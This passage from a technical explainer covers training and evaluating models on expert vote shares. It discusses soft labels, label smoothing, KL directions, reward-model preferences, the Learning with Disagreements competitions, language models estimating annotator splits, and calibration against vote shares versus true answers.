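Adding the second task improved accuracy on parts of speech from 85.7% to as much as 86.8%, averaged over ten runs. On a yes/no task of judging whether a stem belongs to a word, accuracy rose from 73.6% to as much as 77.1%. But the official labels did not come from a majority of the same votes, so the two-output networks had extra information. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the majority label in place of the official one, so that both kinds of network learned from the same votes.

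The improvement remained, at 0.8 points on parts of speech and up to 6.1 on stems. But on stems, F1 fell from 58.9 to 57.9 while accuracy rose from 71.3% to 77.5%, so those networks got more items right overall without getting better across both answers.

The study also compared two directions of KL divergence for the vote-share output. The standard direction heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to an answer that some annotators chose. The reversed direction penalises a model that gives probability to answers that annotators rarely chose. The reversed direction usually scored best, but not by a significant margin.

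For a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the reversed divergence is zero when the model matches the target and ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 at (1, 0, 0). Singh and colleagues reject the reversed direction because they mistakenly place its lowest value for this target at (1, 0, 0). The two directions favour different outputs only when the model cannot match the target exactly.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing also produces a soft target, but without using the panel's votes. It takes a hard label and moves a fixed share ε of the probability evenly to all *K* answers:

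smoothed target = (1 − ε) × hard label + ε/*K*

With two answers, smoothing with ε = 0.1 changes the label (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05). The score gap then settles at ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so smoothing also stops confidence from growing without limit.

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, regardless of how much the experts disagreed. The smoothed target is (0.95, 0.05) for both a 3–2 case and a 5–0 case, while the vote shares are (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0). Smoothing also treats all wrong answers as equally plausible. If a photo of an automobile is labeled using ten categories, truck and frog each get 1%, although people confuse automobiles with trucks far more often than with frogs. When the majority is wrong on a 3–2 vote, smoothing leaves 95% on the wrong answer, while the vote share leaves 60%.

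Smoothing can therefore limit overconfidence in general, but it can't teach a model which cases divide the panel. It can also reduce accuracy. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, smoothing the confidence-weighted hard labels lowered F1 on the vaccine tweets from 73.1 to 68.8 and left it almost unchanged on the debunked claims.

### Preferences between two responses

The same choice of target arises when experts compare two responses from a language model. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual way to link scores to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model. If *g* is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then:

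chance that an expert prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*))

The loss is the same cross-entropy as in the yes/no case, with "prefers A" in place of yes. If 7 of 10 experts prefer A, the soft-label loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, while the majority-label loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The loss also keeps falling when a 10–0 vote is used as a raw share, but adding one vote to each side makes A's share 11/12, and the loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.40.

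The size of the gaps matters because a language model often has to trade one quality against another. Suppose experts prefer the more concise of two responses by 6 to 4, and the more accurate of two responses by 9 to 1. A simple reward model adds one number for conciseness and another for accuracy. Trained on vote shares, it learns 0.41 for conciseness and 2.20 for accuracy, so an accurate but long response beats a concise but inaccurate one by 1.79. Trained on majority labels, with equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, it raises both numbers at the same rate and scores those two responses equally, although the experts cared far more about accuracy.

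Soft preference labels also depend on the Bradley–Terry model being roughly right. If 7 in 10 experts prefer A to B and 7 in 10 prefer B to C, the two score gaps add up to 1.69, and the model predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. But if the experts belong to two schools with different priorities, they may split 50–50 between A and C, and then no set of three scores can fit all the votes.

Many pairs have a verdict from only one person. The vote share for such a pair is 0 or 1, so the reward model can learn a 70% preference only from similar pairs that other people judged differently. The calculation also doesn't show whether soft labels lead to a better language model. Singh and colleagues tested only classification and left generative models to later work.

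### Effects on accuracy

In classification, soft labels have often matched majority labels in accuracy and sometimes beaten them, usually by a small margin. The broadest comparison is still the 2021 survey, in which Uma and colleagues tested 17 training methods on six datasets and averaged 10 or 30 runs of each. The table shows how accurately four of those methods matched the official (gold) answers.

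| Task | Majority label | Soft label | Gold label | Gold label with soft label as second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 78.1% | 79.8% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Relations in medical text | 75.2% | 75.6% | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| Whether one text implies another | 60.7% | 60.9% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| LabelMe scene photos | 80.2% | 84.7% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10H object photos | 65.3% | 66.5% | 65.6% | 62.3% |
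| References in text | 90.7% | 92.9% | none for training | 93.0%, with an estimated label |

Soft labels beat majority labels on all six tasks, but by less than half a point on two of them. The comparison also favours soft labels, because Uma and colleagues reported only the best-performing way of making them for each dataset. On the tasks where soft labels gained most, hard labels chosen by a better method than majority vote recovered much of the gain. Hard labels from the Dawid–Skene method reached 83.6% on LabelMe, and hard labels from a similar method reached 92.9% on references in text, the same as soft labels.

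Gold labels beat soft labels by 9 to 13 points on three tasks where the crowd was often wrong. On part-of-speech tagging and LabelMe, for example, the average annotator was right less than 70% of the time, and soft labels retain those errors. Soft labels beat gold labels only on CIFAR-10H, where each photo had about 51 votes from people who were right 95% of the time.

Uma and colleagues concluded from these results that soft labels work best when each item has many good judgements, and that mixing them with gold labels generally works best otherwise. The evidence for mixing is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Mixing produced a statistically significant gain of about a point on parts of speech, but its gains on medical text and text implication were smaller and not significant. On both photo tasks, it did worse than gold labels alone.

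Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on three datasets. They used existing networks, kept fixed, to turn each text or image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small classifier on those numbers. They repeated each experiment with ten random starts.

| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
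| POPQUORN: politeness of a text | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H, selected to include more contested photos | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Only the gain on ChaosNLI was statistically significant, and it may not come entirely from the labels, since tuning also gave the soft-label classifier larger batches and a learning rate ten times higher. ChaosNLI has both heavy disagreement and 100 votes per item. POPQUORN has about as much disagreement but far fewer votes, and the photos have many votes but less disagreement. These results fit the idea that soft labels need both heavy disagreement and many votes to help, although three datasets are too few to establish it.

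The models' probabilities moved closer to the annotators' vote shares on all three datasets, even where accuracy did not improve. The KL divergence from those shares fell by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on POPQUORN and 32% on the photos. The paper's abstract gives 32% as the average, but the three reductions average about 20%.

Neither study used a panel of professionals, but *Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) included one. Its data covered 717 urine cultures from hospital patients. Medical experts had judged from the patients' records whether each patient had a urinary tract infection, and rated their confidence from 5 to 10. They discussed any case rated 6 or lower with a colleague until they agreed. The study converted a rating of 8 into a soft label of 80%, and compared many ways of training on hard and soft labels over 1,000 repetitions.

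The best soft-label methods were no better than the best hard-label methods at separating infected from uninfected patients, though they reproduced the experts' confidence much more closely. Soft labels showed no clear advantage with little training data either, perhaps because the task was easy. Training on 5% of the cases worked almost as well as training on 80%. The test also used the experts' own labels as the answer key, so a model could not have scored higher by correcting their mistakes.

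### When soft labels improve accuracy

Soft labels often improve accuracy only slightly because they usually favour the same answer as the majority vote. If each expert has a 60% chance of saying yes to a certain kind of case, yes votes average 60% and a majority of five experts says yes 68% of the time. With enough examples, a model trained on either target predicts yes. Soft labels can then improve accuracy only by helping the model learn that answer from fewer examples.

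With soft labels, a model can learn which answer the experts favour from somewhat fewer cases. Majority labels treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, so chance in close votes adds more noise to them than to vote shares. In this example, a developer would need about 35% more cases with majority labels to be equally sure of the favoured answer. The difference matters for a rare disease with 50 examples, but hardly at all for a common one with 50,000.

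de Vries and Thierens showed the same effect in a simulation. They drew points from two overlapping clouds and estimated the centre of one cloud, using either hard labels or the exact probability that each point belonged to it. Soft labels gave better estimates, most of all with few points or when one cloud was rare, and the advantage shrank towards zero as the number of points grew. The researchers then added random errors to the soft labels and kept the hard labels perfect. Soft labels still won with very few points, but beyond about 50 points the hard labels were better.

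Their larger experiment used 17 public datasets. For each one, they trained a model, treated its answers as the truth, and hid some of the information behind those answers so that the remaining data left them uncertain. This gave them exact soft labels. Groups of models trained on soft labels beat groups trained on hard labels by a significant margin with three of the four types of classifier tested.

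The researchers also distorted the soft labels in ways that imitate human misjudgement. Their strongest setting for overestimation raised a true 70% to about 94%, before some random variation was added. Soft labels still led to higher accuracy than hard labels under this kind of distortion. When the errors were purely random and there was little initial uncertainty, hard labels did as well or slightly better. Consistently overconfident experts may therefore damage soft labels less than experts whose stated confidence is erratic.

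Soft labels can also make a model less accurate than majority labels would, even with unlimited data. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of scan apart. Of these scans, 60% show a faint tumour, and each expert has a 60% chance of saying yes to them. The other 40% are healthy, and each expert has a 5% chance of saying yes. On average, 38% of the votes are yes, so a model trained on soft labels predicts no for every scan and is right 40% of the time. With 51 experts, the majority says yes on 93% of the tumours and almost none of the healthy scans. About 56% of the majority labels are therefore yes, so a model trained on them predicts yes for every scan and is right 60% of the time.

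The soft-label model fails here because the experts' confident votes on healthy scans outweigh their hesitant but correct votes on scans with tumours. A large panel's majority vote removes that hesitation before training, but a five-expert panel's vote doesn't remove enough of it. Only 41% of the majority labels are yes, and both models answer no.

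## Training the model to reproduce the full distribution of verdicts

A developer who wants to predict how a panel would split can train the model on the raw vote shares or on each expert's verdict separately.

### Why single verdicts teach the shares

Suppose that a share *p* of the panel gives a certain answer and the model gives that answer probability *q*. On each pass through the data, the developer draws one of the panel's verdicts on the case at random and trains on it as a hard label. The draw lands on that answer with probability *p*, and the loss is then −ln *q*. Summed over the possible answers, the expected loss is

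−Σ *p* ln *q*

which is exactly the soft-label loss. Subtracting the panel's entropy, which the model can't change, leaves the KL divergence. The logarithm of any number *x* is at most *x* − 1, and equals it only when *x* = 1. So, summing over the answers that received votes:

KL = −Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*) ≥ −Σ *p*(*q*/*p* − 1) = 1 − Σ *q* ≥ 0

The divergence is zero only when *q* = *p* for every answer, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's output equals the panel's distribution, however the developer supplies the votes.

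Individual training steps differ between drawing a verdict and using the soft label. When the model outputs 0.7 for yes on the 3–2 case, a yes verdict gives a slope of −0.3 and a no verdict gives +0.7. Three draws in five are yes, so the average slope is +0.1, the same as for the soft label. On a 5–0 case, every draw is the same and the two methods take identical steps, so drawing verdicts adds noise only where the experts disagree.

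Because of this equivalence, any training program that accepts one label per case can train a model to reproduce the full distribution of verdicts. This includes the standard programs for fine-tuning a language model on written answers.

### Forward and reverse KL

Cross-entropy training minimises the forward KL divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which weights each answer by *p*, the share of the panel that chose it. The reverse divergence, Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*), weights each answer by *q*, the probability the model assigns to it. The table compares the two divergences for a panel that splits (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) over three answers.

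| Model's output | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.51 |

Forward KL is infinite for (1, 0, 0) because that output rules out answers that 40% of the panel gave.

The direction of KL matters when the model can't fit every case. Suppose the model can't tell this case from another on which the whole panel chose the first answer, so it gives both the same output. Forward KL is then lowest at the average of the two targets, (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Reverse KL is infinite for any output that gives the second or third answer some probability, because nobody chose those answers on the unanimous case. Only (1, 0, 0) keeps it finite, so the model learns to put all its probability on the first answer.

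Adding a small count to every answer removes the infinite penalty for giving probability to an answer no expert chose, but reverse KL still tends to favor the most common answer. If the unanimous target becomes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), reverse KL is lowest at about (0.90, 0.06, 0.04). A developer who wants the model to reproduce the panel's spread should use forward KL.

### A test with 51 votes per photo

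Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the ways of delivering votes using the 10,000 photos of CIFAR-10H. They trained image networks from scratch on 8,000 of the photos and tested them on the other 2,000, repeating this with ten random seeds and a different split for each. The sampled-vote networks received one newly drawn vote per photo on each of 200 passes through the training photos.

| Training method | Accuracy | Log loss against vote shares | Calibration error | Entropy correlation |
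|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.728 | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.626 | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.553 | 0.098 | 0.25 |
| Soft labels | 86.9% | 0.510 | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Sampled votes | 87.0% | 0.505 | 0.019 | 0.39 |

Log loss is the cross-entropy on the test photos. The entropy correlation measures how closely the network's uncertainty follows the voters' disagreement across photos. Mixup is a common training method that blends pairs of photos and their labels.

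Soft labels and sampled votes did not differ significantly on any of the four measures, as expected from the equivalence. Both cut the log loss by about 30% compared with majority labels. Accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, not much more than the usual variation between seeds. Mixup had the highest accuracy but the worst calibration error, so choosing by accuracy would have selected a model that predicted the votes poorly.

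As a control, the researchers shuffled the vote distributions across photos before sampling, so each photo got another photo's votes. Accuracy fell to 12%, and the log loss rose to 2.30, about what a network scores by giving each of the ten categories 10%. The calibration error, however, was only 0.029, less than half that of the majority-trained networks, because a network that is seldom right can still be well calibrated if its confidence is equally low. The shuffle gave most photos of cats the votes for some other category, so it destroyed the information about what each photo shows as well as how much people disagreed. Shuffling only among photos with the same majority label would have isolated the value of the disagreement.

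A further test shows that the draws have to change during training. Log loss was 0.503 with a new vote on every pass, 0.546 when each drawn vote was kept for five passes, and 0.669 when it was kept for 50. With 50 passes per vote, a network trains on only four draws per photo in the whole run.

### Small panels

Few developers can afford 51 experts per case. If 60% of all qualified experts would say yes, the share of yes verdicts in a random panel of *n* experts has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/*n*), which is 0.22 for five experts and 0.07 for fifty. A panel of five would split 3–2 for yes, matching the true 60%, only 35% of the time, and 32% of the time most of the panel would say no.

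Errors of this kind partly cancel in training. If a hundred similar cases each have five verdicts, the model can learn the share of experts who favor each verdict from 500 examples, and the standard error drops to about 0.02. But a large network can also fit each case separately. It then learns 80% for one case and 40% for the next, when the cases differ only in which five experts judged them. The same variation between small panels limits how well a developer can test a model on their votes.

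Training on one vote at a time may help. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained models on 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per photo, drawn from the full set. They supplied single votes either by random sampling or by going through the recorded votes in a fixed, shuffled order, one per pass, so that every vote was used equally. With five votes, the log loss was 0.586 for soft labels, 0.560 for sampled votes and 0.565 for votes in a fixed order. Single votes gave a lower log loss than soft labels at every panel size, by 0.02 to 0.04.

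The researchers describe the effect as strongest with five or ten votes, but their averages don't show this clearly. The advantage of sampled votes was 0.026 with five votes per photo and 0.034 with 50. Each comparison uses only five seeds, so the test can't give a p-value below 0.03 even when all five agree, and none of the 12 comparisons is significant after correcting for their number. Soft labels did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests how noisy averages over five seeds can be.

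It isn't clear why single votes would do better. The networks trained on them ended up where the loss is less sensitive to small changes in the weights, with a peak curvature of 105 compared with 242 for soft labels. Researchers often associate such flat regions with better performance on new data, but this study didn't establish that they caused the gain. For a panel of five, single votes are worth trying because they require no extra resources. The fixed order requires the individual votes, while random sampling requires only the share of votes for each verdict.

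### Grades that have an order

Suppose a panel grades the severity of a disease from 1 to 5, and 60% of the experts choose grade 2 while 40% choose grade 3. Two models correctly put 60% on grade 2, but one puts the remaining 40% on grade 4 and the other puts it on grade 5. Total variation, a standard measure of the share of probability in the wrong place, is 0.4 for both models. Wasserstein distance multiplies the misplaced share by how far it has to move, so it is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the first model and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the second. For more complicated distributions, the developer can calculate running totals of the experts' shares and the model's shares from the lowest grade upwards, then add up the absolute gaps between the two totals at each grade.

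| Running total up to grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Model that moves votes to grade 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Model that moves votes to grade 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |

Several popular measures ignore the order of grades. Kurniawan and colleagues proposed "soft accuracy", which adds up the overlap between the model's probabilities and the panel's shares. This equals one minus the total variation distance, so both models above score 0.6. For unordered answers, soft accuracy is easier to interpret than the alternatives. If the panel splits 50–50 and the model outputs 20–80, soft accuracy is 0.7, while a measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, is above 0.9 out of 1.

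### Keeping track of each expert

A model with a separate output for each expert is the most direct way to keep track of who disagrees with whom. Xu and Jurgens describe the general design, which Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran applied to large language-processing networks in 2022. A shared network turns the case into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each expert turns those numbers into that expert's probabilities. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropies over the experts who judged the case. The output layers for experts who didn't judge it aren't updated, but the shared network still learns from the experts who did. Averaging the predicted probabilities across experts gives a forecast of the vote shares.

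If the same two of five experts always dissent on one kind of case, the five outputs approach 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the model predicts a 3–2 vote every time. If instead each expert says yes 60% of the time, independently of the others, all five outputs approach 0.6. The model predicts that 35% of such cases will get a 3–2 vote for yes and 8% a unanimous yes.

Having a separate output for each grader also helps when different experts judge different cases. If a strict grader saw a scan, its recorded share of positive verdicts is lower than it would have been with a lenient one. A model with separate outputs can estimate the missing verdicts and so predict how the whole panel would vote. Xu and Jurgens cite Jury Learning, a system that lets its user choose the members of a jury and then predicts their votes.

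Each output layer needs enough verdicts from its own expert, which is a problem when hundreds of people each judge a few cases. Many newer models therefore give each expert a short list of learned numbers, called an embedding, and feed it into one shared output along with the case. Such a model can handle thousands of annotators. Some also add the KL divergence between the predicted and recorded shares of verdicts to the loss, to learn individual verdicts and the overall split together. None of these designs can predict a particular new expert's verdicts without some information about that person.

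Training on every verdict as a separate example identifies the dissenters only if the developer also feeds in who gave each verdict. Otherwise, it has nearly the same effect as training on soft labels. The main difference is that a case with 20 verdicts counts four times as much as a case with five, while soft labels usually give every case equal weight. Training also takes longer because the dataset grows with the number of verdicts.

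This simple method still does well. Kurniawan and colleagues tested 14 training methods on six datasets, with two language models of different sizes and six measures of success. Some methods gave more weight to cases whose annotators tended to agree with the majority, while others combined predictions for individual annotators or trained directly on the measures used for scoring. Training on separate verdicts or on soft labels did best in most cases, so a developer who only needs the shares has little reason to start with anything more complicated.

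### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

LeWiDi, the Learning with Disagreements competition, has run three times since 2021. The first edition had five datasets of text and images (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, 2021). It scored systems on both their top answer and their cross-entropy against the annotators' distribution. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted results. That team put most of its effort into CIFAR-10H, where it trained on majority labels and gained from a stronger network and a better optimiser. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) reports that 30 groups submitted predictions to the second competition, which covered only subjective tasks because its organisers considered majority labels obviously inappropriate for them.

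In the 2025 competition, systems predicted the distribution of verdicts on each item and, as a separate task, each named annotator's verdict. Leonardelli and colleagues supplied four datasets:

- about 7,000 replies that four to six people had each rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6
- about 18,800 social media exchanges in nine languages, judged ironic or not by about five people each
- 500 pairs of questions that the same four people had rated as paraphrases from −5 to 5
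- 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or neither, with more than one answer allowed.

Predictions were scored by Wasserstein distance for the ordered ratings and by Manhattan distance for the other two datasets. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and recorded shares, and it was adjusted where annotators could give several answers. Fifteen teams took part. The table shows the scores of the three highest-ranked systems and two simple baselines on the distribution task, where lower is better.

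| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most common distribution for every item | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random guess | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

All three systems first predicted each annotator's verdict, then combined the predictions into a distribution. Opt-ICL, the overall winner, used a large language model that its team had trained on more than 40 datasets with human disagreement and then on each competition dataset. Its prompt for each annotator included as many of that person's past verdicts as possible. DeMeVa also used a large language model, with ten examples per annotator. twinhter was a much smaller network trained on pairs of a text and an annotator.

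The small network beat the large language models on the inference data and on predicting individuals in the paraphrase data. In both datasets, the same four people had judged nearly every item, so there was plenty of evidence about each of them. All three systems also used the annotators' written explanations of their verdicts. An explanation of the item being predicted reveals much of the verdict, so scores obtained with it would overstate how well a system predicts verdicts on new cases.

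The irony data was harder, and is closer to what a developer would have with many annotators and few verdicts per case. Opt-ICL's score of 0.422 means that its predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the simple baseline. Some of that error is unavoidable. If, for every reply, 30% of all annotators would call it ironic, a perfect forecast would still differ from the share recorded from five votes by 17 points on average. On the individual task, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of the irony verdicts wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common verdict, so knowing an annotator's past verdicts helped only a little.

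The teams disagreed about the value of personal details such as age and nationality. Opt-ICL found that these details made almost no difference once the prompt contained examples of the annotator's verdicts. The McMaster team used a smaller network and found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions. Past verdicts probably already contain most of what such details could add. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people.

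Leonardelli and colleagues chose the new measures because earlier work had found that cross-entropy sometimes ranks predictions in counterintuitive ways. But Manhattan distance also has a fault when panels are small. If 10% of all annotators would call a reply ironic, a panel of five will include none of them 59% of the time. A model that outputs 0% will differ from the panel's recorded share by 10 percentage points on average, while a model that outputs the true 10% will differ by 12. Manhattan distance therefore gives a better score to a model that predicts no dissent when dissent is rare. Wasserstein distance has the same fault because it also adds up absolute differences. Cross-entropy and squared differences don't, because on average they are lowest when the model outputs the true share.

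The same problem arises in training. The team PromotionGo, which tied for first place in predicting the irony distributions, trained its networks on absolute differences to match the competition's measure. That suits a competition, but a hospital that wants to know when one doctor in ten would object should train on cross-entropy or squared error. If the grades are ordered, it can use the squared differences between the running totals of the predicted and actual distributions, so that the loss takes the order into account.

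### Asking a language model how people would vote

If a language model could estimate how a panel would split, a developer could avoid most of the cost of collecting votes. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this with models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used five yes/no datasets. One covered hate speech, another which of two chatbot responses is more helpful, and the other three whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. From each dataset, they took 1,000 random items and another 200 contested items, on which the minority held between a third and half of the votes.

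To get a distribution from a model, the researchers either asked it what percentage of annotators would say yes or collected ten answers to the same question and counted them. The stated percentages were closer to the real vote shares than the counts were in 92.5% of the comparisons on random items and 98.3% on contested ones. The counts were usually better at identifying the majority's choice.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to counting, because the prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that follows this instruction perfectly gives the majority answer every time, even when annotators split 60–40. The result shows that developers shouldn't estimate disagreement from repeated best guesses, but not how well a model would do if each prompt asked for the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator, or if its developer had trained it to give such verdicts.

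Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps by comparing ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base models. The reasoning models had undergone reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code. The table shows how far the stated percentages were from the real shares on contested items, averaged over the five datasets and all model sizes. The prompts contained no examples.

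| Type of model | Average error on contested items |
|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 26 points |
| Chat model, asked to reason first | 21 points |
| Reasoning model | 25 points |

Reasoning models beat the chat models in only 18% of the comparisons on contested items, and longer reasoning rarely helped. On random items, neither type had a consistent advantage. To look for a cause, the researchers read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's response took account of people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage this, but 40 cases can't establish it.

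None of these errors is small. The minority share on contested items is always between a third and a half, so a model that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 17 points. Even the best model size in each setting usually had a larger error than that. Always answering 50% would be useless on ordinary items, but the comparison shows that the language models often failed to recognise contested ones. On random items, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement reached 0.46 for hate speech but only 0.23 for chatbot responses.

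Larger models improved more at predicting the majority than at estimating the split on contested items. Adding five examples to the prompt improved the estimates for hate speech but worsened them for chatbot responses. Newer models have since overtaken all those in this study, so the exact errors are probably out of date. The gap between predicting the majority and predicting the split is a better reason for caution, since most training and testing still reward a single right answer.

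Ni and colleagues trained two small language models on thousands of items with several human labels each, minimizing the squared error between the predicted and recorded vote shares. One or both beat the best large-model results on the random hate speech items, all the emotion data and the contested chatbot responses, where one small model missed by only 9 points on average. But on the random chatbot responses, the small models' uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with the annotators' disagreement, and the large models did better without any human votes. A developer considering replacing the panel with a language model should therefore first collect real votes on a sample of cases, including some contested ones, and check the model's estimates against them.

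## Calibration to the experts' vote shares and calibration to the true answer

A model can predict a panel's vote shares perfectly and still leave its user with the wrong idea of how often the panel is right. Before calling the model's probabilities accurate, a developer has to choose whether to compare them with the experts' vote shares or with the true answers.

A model is calibrated to vote shares if, across the cases where it outputs 60% for an answer, an average of 60% of experts give that answer. It is calibrated to the true answer if that answer is correct in 60% of those cases. Votes are enough to check calibration to shares, but checking calibration to the truth requires outcome labels, such as biopsy results.

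### Computing the expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, computed it by sorting test cases into 15 bins according to the model's confidence in its top answer. For each bin, they took the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

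ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

If a model is 90% confident on 100 cases and right on 80 of them, that bin has a gap of 0.10.

The formula does not specify which answer counts as right. Suppose the experts in the running example err independently, yes and no are equally common, and a model outputs the panel's exact vote shares. The model's top answer is then always the majority's answer.

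| Vote | Share of cases | Model's confidence | Top answer is correct | Top answer matches the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 44% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| 5–0 | 17% | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |

The model's ECE against the true answers is 0.44 × 0.10 + 0.39 × 0.127 + 0.17 × 0.014 = 0.096. Its ECE against the majority labels is 0.44 × 0.40 + 0.39 × 0.20 = 0.254. Its ECE against the share of experts who gave the model's answer is zero.

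Two other models that pick the same answers but state different confidence get very different results.

| Model's confidence on 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 | ECE, true answers | ECE, majority labels | ECE, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80%, 100% | 0.096 | 0.254 | 0 |
| 70%, 93%, 98.6% | 0 | 0.163 | 0.096 |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.163 | 0 | 0.254 |

All three models are right 83.7% of the time, but each is perfectly calibrated against one reference and badly calibrated against the other two. An ECE therefore means little unless the paper reporting it states which reference it used.

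Even an ECE of zero against the true answers isn't enough. A model could achieve it by putting 83.7% on the majority's answer in every case, but its user then couldn't tell a 3–2 case from a 5–0 case.

### From a vote to the chance of being right

In those tables, the majority's chance of being right depends only on the margin of the vote, because opposing votes cancel. Each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds by 7/3, so a 5–0 majority has odds of (7/3)⁵, or 69.2 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%.

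A model calibrated to vote shares is therefore underconfident about the true answer by 10 percentage points on a 3–2 case and 13 on a 4–1 case, and slightly overconfident on a unanimous one.

For the same vote share, the probability that the majority is right can also vary with panel size. Votes of 3–2, 9–6 and 15–10 all give a share of 60%, but the margins are one, three and five votes, so the majority is right 70%, 93% and 98.6% of the time. A developer who pools cases from small and large panels therefore can't convert every 60% share into the same probability.

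The chance that a vote is right also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose only one scan in ten shows a tumour, and experts are right 70% of the time whether or not a scan shows one. A 3–2 vote for a tumour is then right only 21% of the time, and a 5–0 vote 88% of the time.

### When the experts err together

Those figures assume independent errors. Suppose instead that something misleads all five experts into the same wrong answer on a tenth of cases, and that they still err independently on the rest. The panel then reaches a correct unanimous verdict on 0.9 × 0.168 = 15.1% of cases and a wrong one on 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 = 10.2%, so a unanimous vote is right only about 60% of the time. A 4–1 vote is still right 93% of the time, because the shared mistake always produces a unanimous vote.

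This example is deliberately extreme, and it also lowers each expert's accuracy from 70% to 63%. But even if all five experts err together on only 1% of cases, a unanimous vote is right 93% of the time, no more often than a 4–1 vote.

The panel with misleading scans from the discussion of majority voting is a fairer comparison because each expert is still right 70% of the time overall (80% on ordinary scans and 20% on the one-sixth of scans that are misleading).

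| Vote | Share | Right, independent errors | Right, one scan in six misleading | Right, all wrong on a tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 93% | 82% | 93% |
| 5–0 | 100% | 98.6% | 83% | 60% |

With the misleading scans included, the fifth vote adds almost nothing, and collecting more votes on each case would not reveal the problem. These experts vote on a misleading scan exactly as they would on an ordinary scan with the opposite answer, so each split is as frequent as it would be among five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time. Yet a unanimous vote from the independent experts would be right 99.9% of the time, not 83%. A developer can't turn vote shares into probabilities of truth without knowing how the experts share their errors, and may not be able to learn this from the votes alone.

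Past a certain point, further agreement can make an answer less likely to be right. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Too good to be true* with a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30% of the time, and the two origins are equally likely beforehand. In 1% of pots, contamination makes the test point to Britain 90% of the time, wherever the pot came from. The chance of a British origin peaks at about 95% after five results in a row for Britain, then falls towards 50%, because a long run of identical results makes contamination more likely. In the extreme version of the running example, a unanimous panel of nine would be right only 27% of the time.

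### Why a perfect forecast of the votes fails the usual test

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that calibration to majority labels makes no sense where people genuinely disagree. They hold that a classifier that predicts the exact distribution of human judgements should count as perfectly calibrated. Such a classifier always picks the majority's answer, so its accuracy against majority labels is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% whenever anyone dissents, and expected calibration error (ECE) treats the difference as an error. The classifier could remove that error only by overstating how much people agree.

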